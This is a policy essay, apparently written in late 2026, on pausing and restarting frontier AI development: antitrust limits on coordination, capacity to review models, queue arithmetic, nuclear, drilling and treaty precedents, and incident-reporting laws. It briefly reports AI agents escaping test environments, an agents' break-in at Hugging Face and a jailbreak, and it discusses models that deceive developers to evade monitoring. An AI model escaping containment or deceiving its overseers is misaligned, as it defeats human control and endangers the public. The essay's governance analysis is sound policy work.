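When OpenAI paused in the summer, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that all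 developers might prefer a slower pace, but each could lose ground by slowing down alone.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme to deal with this:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
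4. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only after they reach certain safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions, which differ in why a developer would stop. The antitrust ratings below are rough judgements, not the paper's.

| Version | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Lower, if each company decides alone |
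| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | High |
| Shared auditor | An agreement to stop if any model fails the auditor's tests | High |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | Low |

The fifth step raises the question of whether developers should restart together or individually. If everyone must wait for the developer whose model failed, the slowest company determines when its rivals can resume. Letting each company resume as soon as it passes rewards preparation, because those with better safeguards can restart sooner. But a developer that discovers a danger might then hesitate to report it, for fear of being the last to restart. A common test with individual restart dates still seems better, provided that an outside auditor runs the tests and developers cannot hide a failure.

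Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle, and it became a practical problem in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of those subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

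The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own, as OpenAI did with its halts. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint includes Amodei's written statement that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, but the case shows why company lawyers might advise against even discussing a shared restart.

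Specialists disagree about how antitrust law applies to a joint slowdown. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He says they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented any delay as a consequence.

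Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to exceed legal requirements. Developers could run a similar risk if they treated a common restart test as the most that anyone should do. The test should be a minimum, with each company free to set a higher standard.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing US protections for joint research would only partly cover such agreements. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, October 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers could use a joint pause to protect their lead over newcomers.

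Congress could grant a narrower exemption that let developers share information about dangerous capabilities and agree on a minimum test for restarting. Each company would still choose its own restart date, and discussions of prices, customers and product launches would remain illegal. New developers would need access to the same information and tests. The exemption would make coordination legal but not mandatory, so a developer that refused to pause could still get ahead of those that paused. By the end of November, Amodei was calling for federal legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run.

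## Review capacity and other bottlenecks

If Congress required a risk assessment before each new training run, as Amodei has proposed, someone would have to check the assessments. Almost any gradual restart would also need reviewers. Once officials replace a general ban with approval of each model or run, developers can resume only as fast as reviewers work, so the restriction can continue in practice for months or years after it legally ends.

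The capacity of existing AI testers is fairly well documented. But no government has yet had to clear a long queue of AI models, so the evidence on such queues comes from nuclear power and oil drilling.

### The people who test models for governments

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings this to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees if CAISI spent it all on them.

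Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million, before the new money |
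| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | Over 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

The staff comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a ratio of about eight to one, probably because it leaves out the loan. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has 93 positions for all its AI work, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

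CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) explains that the administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million a year would pay for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked CAISI to do. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs nearly $100 million, but his bill provides $20 million.

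Funding alone would not fill the posts quickly. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that people able to test models can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". That might suit an emergency, but an evaluator who will return to a developer after a year may have reason to avoid offending it.

CAISI also lacks stable leadership. In April the White House removed one director after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

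In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior agency officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News found critics who feared political interference in the agency's findings, and other people who hoped that closer ties to the President would bring it more money.

### Did the US reviews begin without preparation?

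Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in June 2026 that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). IFP also calls the government largely unprepared, noting that CISA, which helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model weeks after its release.

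Khan's version is too strong. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. The government had experienced testers, but Transformer found that they were only peripherally involved in the decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Officials had not prepared a procedure for turning test results into decisions. They still cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, which suggests that a government can improvise a quick review of one or two models, though nobody has tried it with a dozen.

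### Other places where a review can stall

**Security clearances.** The people who run the government's classified hacking tests need clearances, and the background checks can take months. CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. Secrecy can also slow repairs, because a developer's engineers may learn that their model failed without learning how.

**Compute.** IFP budgets compute at 8% of staff and overhead costs. That may be too little if reviewers must run large automated attacks themselves. Repeating OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which took 700,000 GPU hours, would cost $1.75 million at an assumed $2.50 per GPU hour. That is more than a sixth of CAISI's yearly appropriation. AISI is better supplied, with priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

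**Secure test sites.** Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the models can do without them. Testing these versions is hazardous. During one hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, but someone still has to build and staff them.

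The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using existing centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to test AI models. These centres work mainly for the government, do not depend on AI developers for money, and already have secure facilities and technical staff. The Federation's main aim is independence, since the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) now both sets the test standard and decides which models meet it. However, an extra assessor takes extra time, and would shorten a queue only if its tests replaced some of the NSA's work.

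Without an agreed, published standard for approval, reviewers have to argue about one in each case. In June, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a formal process so that releases would not depend on "one-off" licences. PYMNTS also reported that companies were reluctant to press the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

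**The developer's own engineering** can also be a bottleneck. More reviewers would not have helped Anthropic repair Fable 5's safeguards any faster, or helped OpenAI secure and monitor its training environments any faster. They might even slow such work if the engineers doing it also have to answer the reviewers' questions.

### A queue of twelve models

Suppose that a regulator lifts a halt and requires a review of each model. Twelve models are waiting, 1.5 more arrive each month on average, and reviewers finish two a month. All these figures are invented. The backlog shrinks only by the difference between reviews and arrivals:

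Months to clear the backlog = models waiting ÷ (reviews per month − arrivals per month)

12 ÷ (2 − 1.5) = 24 months

If the regulator hires enough people for a third monthly review, the backlog will clear in 12 ÷ (3 − 1.5) = 8 months. Raising capacity by half cuts the time by two-thirds because the extra review goes entirely towards the backlog. If arrivals instead rose from 1.5 to two a month, two reviews a month would never reduce the backlog.

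Two reviews a month is a plausible figure. CAISI has conducted about 40 evaluations since its creation in 2023, an average of between one and two a month, and some were probably less thorough than a licensing review would be.

Failed reviews make the backlog much harder to clear. If a quarter of the reviewed models fail and return after repairs, a regulator doing two reviews a month will get back an average of half a model a month. With the 1.5 new models, two arrive each month, so the backlog stays at twelve indefinitely. At three reviews a month, it would clear in 16 months, instead of eight if every model passed. A regulator that plans its staffing on the assumption that every model passes will therefore have too few reviewers, or be under pressure to pass models that should fail.

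Regulators can also reduce the work. The table shows the effect of several changes, each applied separately to the original queue with no repeat reviews.

| Change | Assumed effect | Months to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 24 |
| A third monthly review | Half as much capacity again | 8 |
| Triage | A third of the models get a short check that takes a quarter of the usual time | 10 |
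| Shared test results | Each review takes a fifth less work | 12 |
| General licences | Half of the models no longer need an individual review | 5 |

Triage means sorting models before reviewing them. Putting the most valuable or least dangerous models first would help their developers, but would not clear the backlog any sooner unless some models also got a shorter review. Staff could sort a model wrongly after a brief look, and developers would learn which descriptions lead to a shorter review. Giving some of the models in that group a full review at random would discourage developers from tailoring their descriptions to get a shorter one, but would use up some of the time saved.

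Sharing results would let one body rely on tests that another has already done. The United States could gain a good deal from AISI, whose findings appear in the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer noted that those reports list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. But a mistake in a shared test would spread to every regulator that relied on it. Access could also disappear, since *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill.

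The US government has recently made sharing harder. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). Senator Ted Budd questioned two White House officials about the reported instruction in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Details that would help attackers may be worth withholding from the public, but CAISI could still share them with allied testers and publish a short statement of which version it tested, what it tested for, and what it found.

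General licences save the most time in this example because they remove models from the queue, but they also let companies release those models without outside testing. An update can be less safe than the version before it, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a general licence for "minor updates" would need a strict definition of "minor". A licence covering security repairs and low-risk uses would be safer than one covering every new version from an approved developer.

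### Japan's reactor restarts

Japan had 54 power reactors before the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Operators shut down the other reactors, many for routine inspections, and could not get agreement to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two reactors at Ohi then operated under provisional rules until September 2013.

No law in Japan banned nuclear power. The country created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012, and the regulator's stricter safety standards took effect on 8 July 2013. That day, four companies applied for reviews of ten reactors. In March 2014 the regulator gave priority to two reactors at Sendai, whose owner had accepted more demanding assumptions about earthquakes. Sendai 1 restarted on 11 August 2015, 25 months after the application. Tomari 3's owner had applied on the same day, but the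 reactor did not pass its review until July 2025, after a long dispute over whether a fault at the site was active.

Before restarting a reactor that has passed the review, operators also seek the consent of the host town and prefecture. They do this by custom and under agreements with local authorities, although no statute requires it. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 passed its main safety review in December 2017. The regulator barred the plant from operating between April 2021 and December 2023 because of security failings, and the governor of Niigata gave his consent only in November 2025. The reactor restarted in January 2026, eight years after passing the review.

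Courts could stop a plant even after it had restarted. In March 2016, when the Takahama 3 reactor was running, a district court in Otsu barred reactors 3 and 4 from operating. A higher court overturned the order a year later.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was the 15th reactor to restart under the new standards. Operators have permanently closed 21 of the original 54, including the six at Fukushima Daiichi, so 18 others were still waiting almost 15 years after the accident. More reviewers might have sped up some of the technical work, but they could not have secured local consent or resolved lawsuits.

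An AI restart could have a similar chain of approvals, with CAISI, the NSA and the Commerce Department each able to delay a model. If four separate bodies must agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing within a year, the chance that all four agree in time is 41% (0.8⁴). A regulator planning a restart should therefore count every body that can block a model, including those with no formal veto. It could also follow the decision on Sendai and move the best-prepared applicants to the front, which gives the others a reason to prepare. Priority should depend on meeting a demanding technical requirement, so that a company with a poor model cannot move ahead through good paperwork alone.

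### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill. At the end of May the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells.

Companies that served the rigs sued in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order, finding that the department had not adequately explained why one disaster justified stopping every deepwater rig. On 8 July an appeals court refused to restore the order while the case continued, partly because the government had not shown that drilling was likely to resume in the meantime. Four days later the department issued a second order, with a longer explanation and based on equipment type instead of water depth, and drilling remained stopped despite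 the companies' win in court.

The department lifted the second order on 12 October, seven weeks before it was due to expire. But companies now had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed, and the containment equipment was not yet ready. The first permit for a deepwater well of the kind the halt had stopped came on 28 February 2011, 139 days after the halt officially ended. It went to Noble Energy, which had arranged to use containment equipment from the Helix Well Containment Group.

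The department was also short of staff. Its own safety oversight board found in September 2010 that the Gulf region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. Firms that drilled in shallow water, which the six-month order did not cover, also complained of slow permits. Eleven days before the Noble permit, Judge Feldman ordered officials to decide several delayed deepwater applications within 30 days. It is hard to say how much of the 139 days was due to slow officials and how much to missing equipment, but officials could not sensibly have issued the permit before Noble had a way to stop a blowout.

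Oil companies solved part of the problem by having many operators rely on one containment system instead of each building its own. AI developers could similarly share a secure test site or a team that responds to escaped agents, which a regulator could inspect once for all of them. The comparison fails for the most serious accidents, because engineers can eventually cap a well but nobody can recover every copy of a stolen model. The ability to respond after an accident is therefore a weaker reason to approve an AI model than to approve a well.

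Judge Feldman could review whether the drilling order was reasonable, but the export law used against Anthropic largely excludes that kind of review. A developer restricted under that law might not win even the temporary victory that the drilling companies won.

### Models that go out of date in the queue

A reactor changes little while it waits, apart from ageing and its owner's improvements. Sendai 1 was more than 30 years old when it restarted, and its electricity was just as useful as before. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ten weeks apart. A model behind the first twelve in the example queue would wait about six months for its review. By then its developer might have produced two successors, and the approval would cover a product that few customers still wanted.

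Delay also makes the evidence out of date. A safeguard that resisted every known attack in January may fail against a method published in April. IFP expects that test suites can be used for years without major updates, but Astra's full marks on one hacking test suggest that some will need replacing sooner. Reviewers may need to spend much of their time replacing tests.

Instead of repeating a full review for every model, regulators could inspect a developer's research environments, monitoring and incident response once, then check them periodically, as they would a power station. Each new model would still need its own tests of capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. If the developer inspection made up half the work of a full review, leaving it out of later applications would let the same staff test twice as many models.

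A government could also do much of the preparation while the halt is still in force, such as clearing evaluators, equipping test sites and publishing its pass marks. Oil companies similarly worked on containment equipment before they had permission to drill again. If clearing a new evaluator takes six months, starting on the day the halt ends adds six months to the wait.

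## Lifting restrictions when several countries are bound

Slow reviews in one country mostly hurt its own developers, but when several countries share a halt, they also help rival countries that review faster. Each government may fear that another will restart early or never stopped. The order and timing of the restart therefore matter as much as the conditions for restarting.

The country that is behind has more to fear from secret training by the other. Suppose one country is seven months ahead and would need two months to restart its own training. If its rival secretly resumes at the normal pace, the leader can avoid falling behind as long as it finds out within five months. The rival has no such margin, because every month of secret training by the leader puts it further behind.

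The evidence on joint restarts comes from arms control, environmental treaties and proposals for AI.

### How earlier treaties ended

None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies a goal that would end the treaty once achieved, but they show who can leave, how quickly, and what happens to the remaining parties.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until someone gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended it for everyone |
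| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |

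The Washington treaty limited the battleships of five naval powers. After Japan gave notice that it would leave, the treaty required the five to meet within a year, but Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936. During the notice period, its designers worked on the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and a shipyard laid the keel less than a year after the limits lapsed. A country leaving an AI agreement could similarly use its notice period to collect chips and data, then start a large training run on the first permitted day.

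Leaving the NPT frees only the country that leaves. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the treaty, quote its requirement that a departing country explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The country must also give three months' notice, not the six in Finke's survey. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had already served nearly the whole period and owed no new notice. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declared the country in further breach of its inspection agreement. The board also told the UN Security Council that the agency could not verify whether North Korea had diverted nuclear material. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon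 in 2006, and many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal. An AI agreement could prevent a similar dispute over notice by stating that a country that suspends its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

The United States left its ABM Treaty with Russia mainly because of threats from others. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states. An AI agreement between the leading countries could fail in the same way if one of them left because of a country that never joined.

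START, the treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons, expired 14 months before its successor, New START, took effect, and inspections stopped in between. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, although the treaty had no procedure for suspension, and New START has since expired too. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid such gaps by making the duty to accept inspections last longer than the limits on training.

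The ozone agreements offer a better model for changing limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can vote by a large majority to adjust the timetable for cutting harmful chemicals, without ratifying a new treaty. The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to make the first cuts. An AI agreement could similarly let members raise a compute cap by vote and give unequal countries different schedules. But the protocol was meant to phase the chemicals out permanently, so its members did not have to worry about which country would resume production first.

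### Is four months' notice right?

Finke recommends that a country be able to leave an AI agreement with four months' notice after extraordinary events. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free to exceed the limit by the time the data centre is finished, or they may lose their lead.

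Finke cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, while the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. Finke uses the shorter time, which is less than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

This reasoning sets a maximum notice period, and it assumes that the members discover the project on the day construction begins. If both sides then need equally long to train a model, the calculation is:

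Longest safe notice = construction time − time taken to discover the project

| Construction time | Discovered after | Longest safe notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | None |

The last row could apply under a low cap. xAI assembled its first Colossus cluster, with about 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days in 2024. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 1,600 of those chips for ten weeks, and a country might install that many in an existing building within weeks. Finke acknowledges that construction could be faster if the agreement restricted smaller data centres.

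The gap between countries matters too, because an outsider with enough chips may still lack the best methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because US developers often keep their best models internal for longer. President Trump puts the lead at a year or more. If China stayed outside an agreement, a seven-month gap would give the members some time beyond what the table shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if China joined, the next-closest competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A one-year notice period might then be safe, unless the outsider stole a leading model.

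The remaining members also need protection from the country that leaves. If that country already has large data centres, construction times are irrelevant and the remaining members would want as much warning as possible. Four months is a reasonable compromise for Finke's scenario, but one notice period cannot serve both purposes well.

An AI agreement could let members raise the cap quickly in response to an outsider, while requiring a year's notice from any member that wanted to leave. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, offers a precedent for the first rule. Article 21 let some members exceed their limits on warships other than battleships if construction by an outside power threatened their security. They had to tell the other members how much they were adding and why, and the others could then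 add proportionately.

### Who restarts first

Before anyone restarts, each country needs evidence that the others have stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes finding chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

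A complete halt to large-scale training is easier to verify than a limit that allows some of it, because inspectors only have to establish that nobody is doing any. Once some large-scale training is legal, they must measure each run and check that developers have not split a forbidden run into several permitted ones. Countries therefore need better verification as they relax the limits, although they may be tempted to relax inspections too.

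| Order of restart | What countries must be able to verify | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes each step together | Every member's chips and the size of its training runs | The country with fewer chips |
| The leading country goes first | The leader's runs and test results, and that others are still waiting | The country behind |
| A joint project goes first | That nobody else is training, and who can copy the project's models | Both, over control and secrecy |

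**Steps taken together** can have unequal effects, even if they look fair. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top US developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. If the limit applied to the compute used in each training run, US developers could carry out many more runs of the same size. Once the limit exceeded what Chinese developers could use, raising it further would help only the US developers. Negotiators could instead cap each country's total training compute, but they would then have to agree on a ratio. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan demanded equality before giving notice that it would leave the treaty.

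**If the leading country restarted first**, only one country at a time would try training at the new level. If its safeguards failed, the others could learn from the failure before training at that level themselves. But the leader would gain months of progress, so the others would probably demand the test results and perhaps access to the finished model. They would also need a guarantee that the leader would stop at the end of each step.

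The leader could wait instead and let the other country catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about a partial slowdown. It argues that limits on compute or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because China is short of chips and its developers learn a lot from American models through distillation. It estimates that without distillation, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. These figures rest on limited evidence about distillation, so they are weak grounds for a government to risk its lead. But a country that slows down alone can reverse the decision at once, and it needs only enough intelligence about its rival to know when to do so.

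ChinaTalk's argument also bears on whether training or release should resume first. If US developers held back new models for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Chinese officials might therefore see restarting training while keeping releases on hold as an attempt to pull ahead, even if US officials considered it cautious. Countries should agree on when training and releases will each resume.

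**A joint project** would remove the race between its members if everyone else remained restricted. Finke points out that it would still need its own rules for when to stop and continue. It would also need very strong security, because a member that copied the weights could leave with the world's most advanced model. Governments might accept such a project for a few of the largest training runs, but for most work it seems more realistic for countries to lift restrictions in small steps at the same time. This requires a lot of inspection, but no country has to share its best models or let a rival move first.

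### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China agreed to cooperate on AI safety in September 2026, but they did not agree to restrict training. At a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe, Boston 25 News reported. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that they set up a regular dialogue and planned a direct channel for reporting AI incidents.

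Trump ruled out a slowdown immediately afterwards, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he would rather not "integrate" with China while the United States was ahead, which makes a joint project unlikely while he is in office.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually help them agree on a shared test for restarting. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

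After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The agreement did not end the competition between the two countries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, including chips it rents in other countries.

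Trump sounded more open to rules after the summit. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and a long halt to frontier training might well do that.

On 9 November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed a broader agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

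Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing system and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

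None of these initiatives restricts training, but their incident channel may be the most useful part for a future restart. Two countries under a shared halt could use it to announce each training run in advance and to ask about suspicious activity before accusing each other of cheating.

### Writing an agreement before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at the think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. It recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties beforehand, with agreed red lines and separate parts that countries could adopt quickly. Governments would also strengthen their AI safety institutes and set up private diplomatic channels before a crisis. In one of the paper's examples, countries adopted conventions on warning and helping each other within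 five months of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

Another advantage of drafting the rules for ending a halt before a crisis is that each government has some reason to accept rules that are fair to all sides, because none knows exactly which country will be ahead or whose model will have caused the trouble. Once a halt begins, each can work out which timetable favours it. The main drawback is that a draft can go out of date. A compute cap written in 2026 might be far too loose by 2029, so drafters should include a method for setting the cap and leave the number blank.

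A ready-made text would not remove the political obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States sees no reason to limit its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. They also argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Limits on access are a bigger problem for deciding whether to raise a compute cap than for checking compliance with it. Inspectors can learn a great deal about compliance from chips and electricity use, but proving that a model is safe may require much closer access. Each country might have to test its own models using shared methods and repeat a limited number of tests in front of the other's experts.

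Other sceptics think that even a compute cap requires too much trust. Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a nuclear facility, so a government would have to give up an advantage without knowing whether its rival had done the same. He points out that China developed more of its own chip technology when the United States restricted exports.

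This objection is strong for research and for models that can run on a few chips, but weaker for the largest training runs, which are much harder to hide. Export controls are also an imperfect comparison, because China never agreed to them and had strong reasons to get around them. That difference matters less if a country joins an agreement under pressure and later wants to escape it.

Amir would start with human control over lethal decisions and direct communication in a crisis, because each country benefits from these whatever its rivals do. Trump and Xi agreed on a version of both in late 2026, but Trump refused to slow development. This fits Amir's view of what rivals will accept, though it does not rule out their accepting more after a serious accident.

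## Monitoring after release and restoring restrictions

Officials decide whether to ease a restriction using evidence gathered before the restart, whether one country acts alone or several act together. When OpenAI's new safeguards failed in September 2026, the company could stop the training run at once because it was itself monitoring the run. A regulator depends on someone reporting the failure, and then needs the power to restore the restriction.

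### What to watch, and who sees it first

Regulators should track near misses as well as harm, since a near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The deadlines in this table are suggestions and do not come from any law.

| What to watch | Who usually sees it first | Suggested deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| A model leaves its test or training environment | The developer | The same day |
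| Someone finds a serious jailbreak | Outside researchers or attackers | One day after the developer confirms it |
| Criminals use a model in an attack | The victim or the police | One day after the developer learns of it |
| The rate of severe monitor flags | The developer | Weekly |
| Compute used for each class of model | The developer or the data centre's owner | Weekly |

The developer is often the first to know about a problem, but it has the most to lose by reporting it. Regulators therefore need other sources, such as employees, customers and researchers. For example, the government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon.

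### Three state laws

Three US states have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents: *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
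| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule | Every three months, unless the agency agrees to another schedule |
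| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. It includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is injured or killed. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only kind of incident that counts without harm, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

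This definition would not have covered most of the events that led to restrictions in 2026. The Fable 5 jailbreak caused no known injury and involved no deception by the model. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face either, though lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The September escape raises the same question. The laws probably did not require developers to report these events, though they might have done so anyway.

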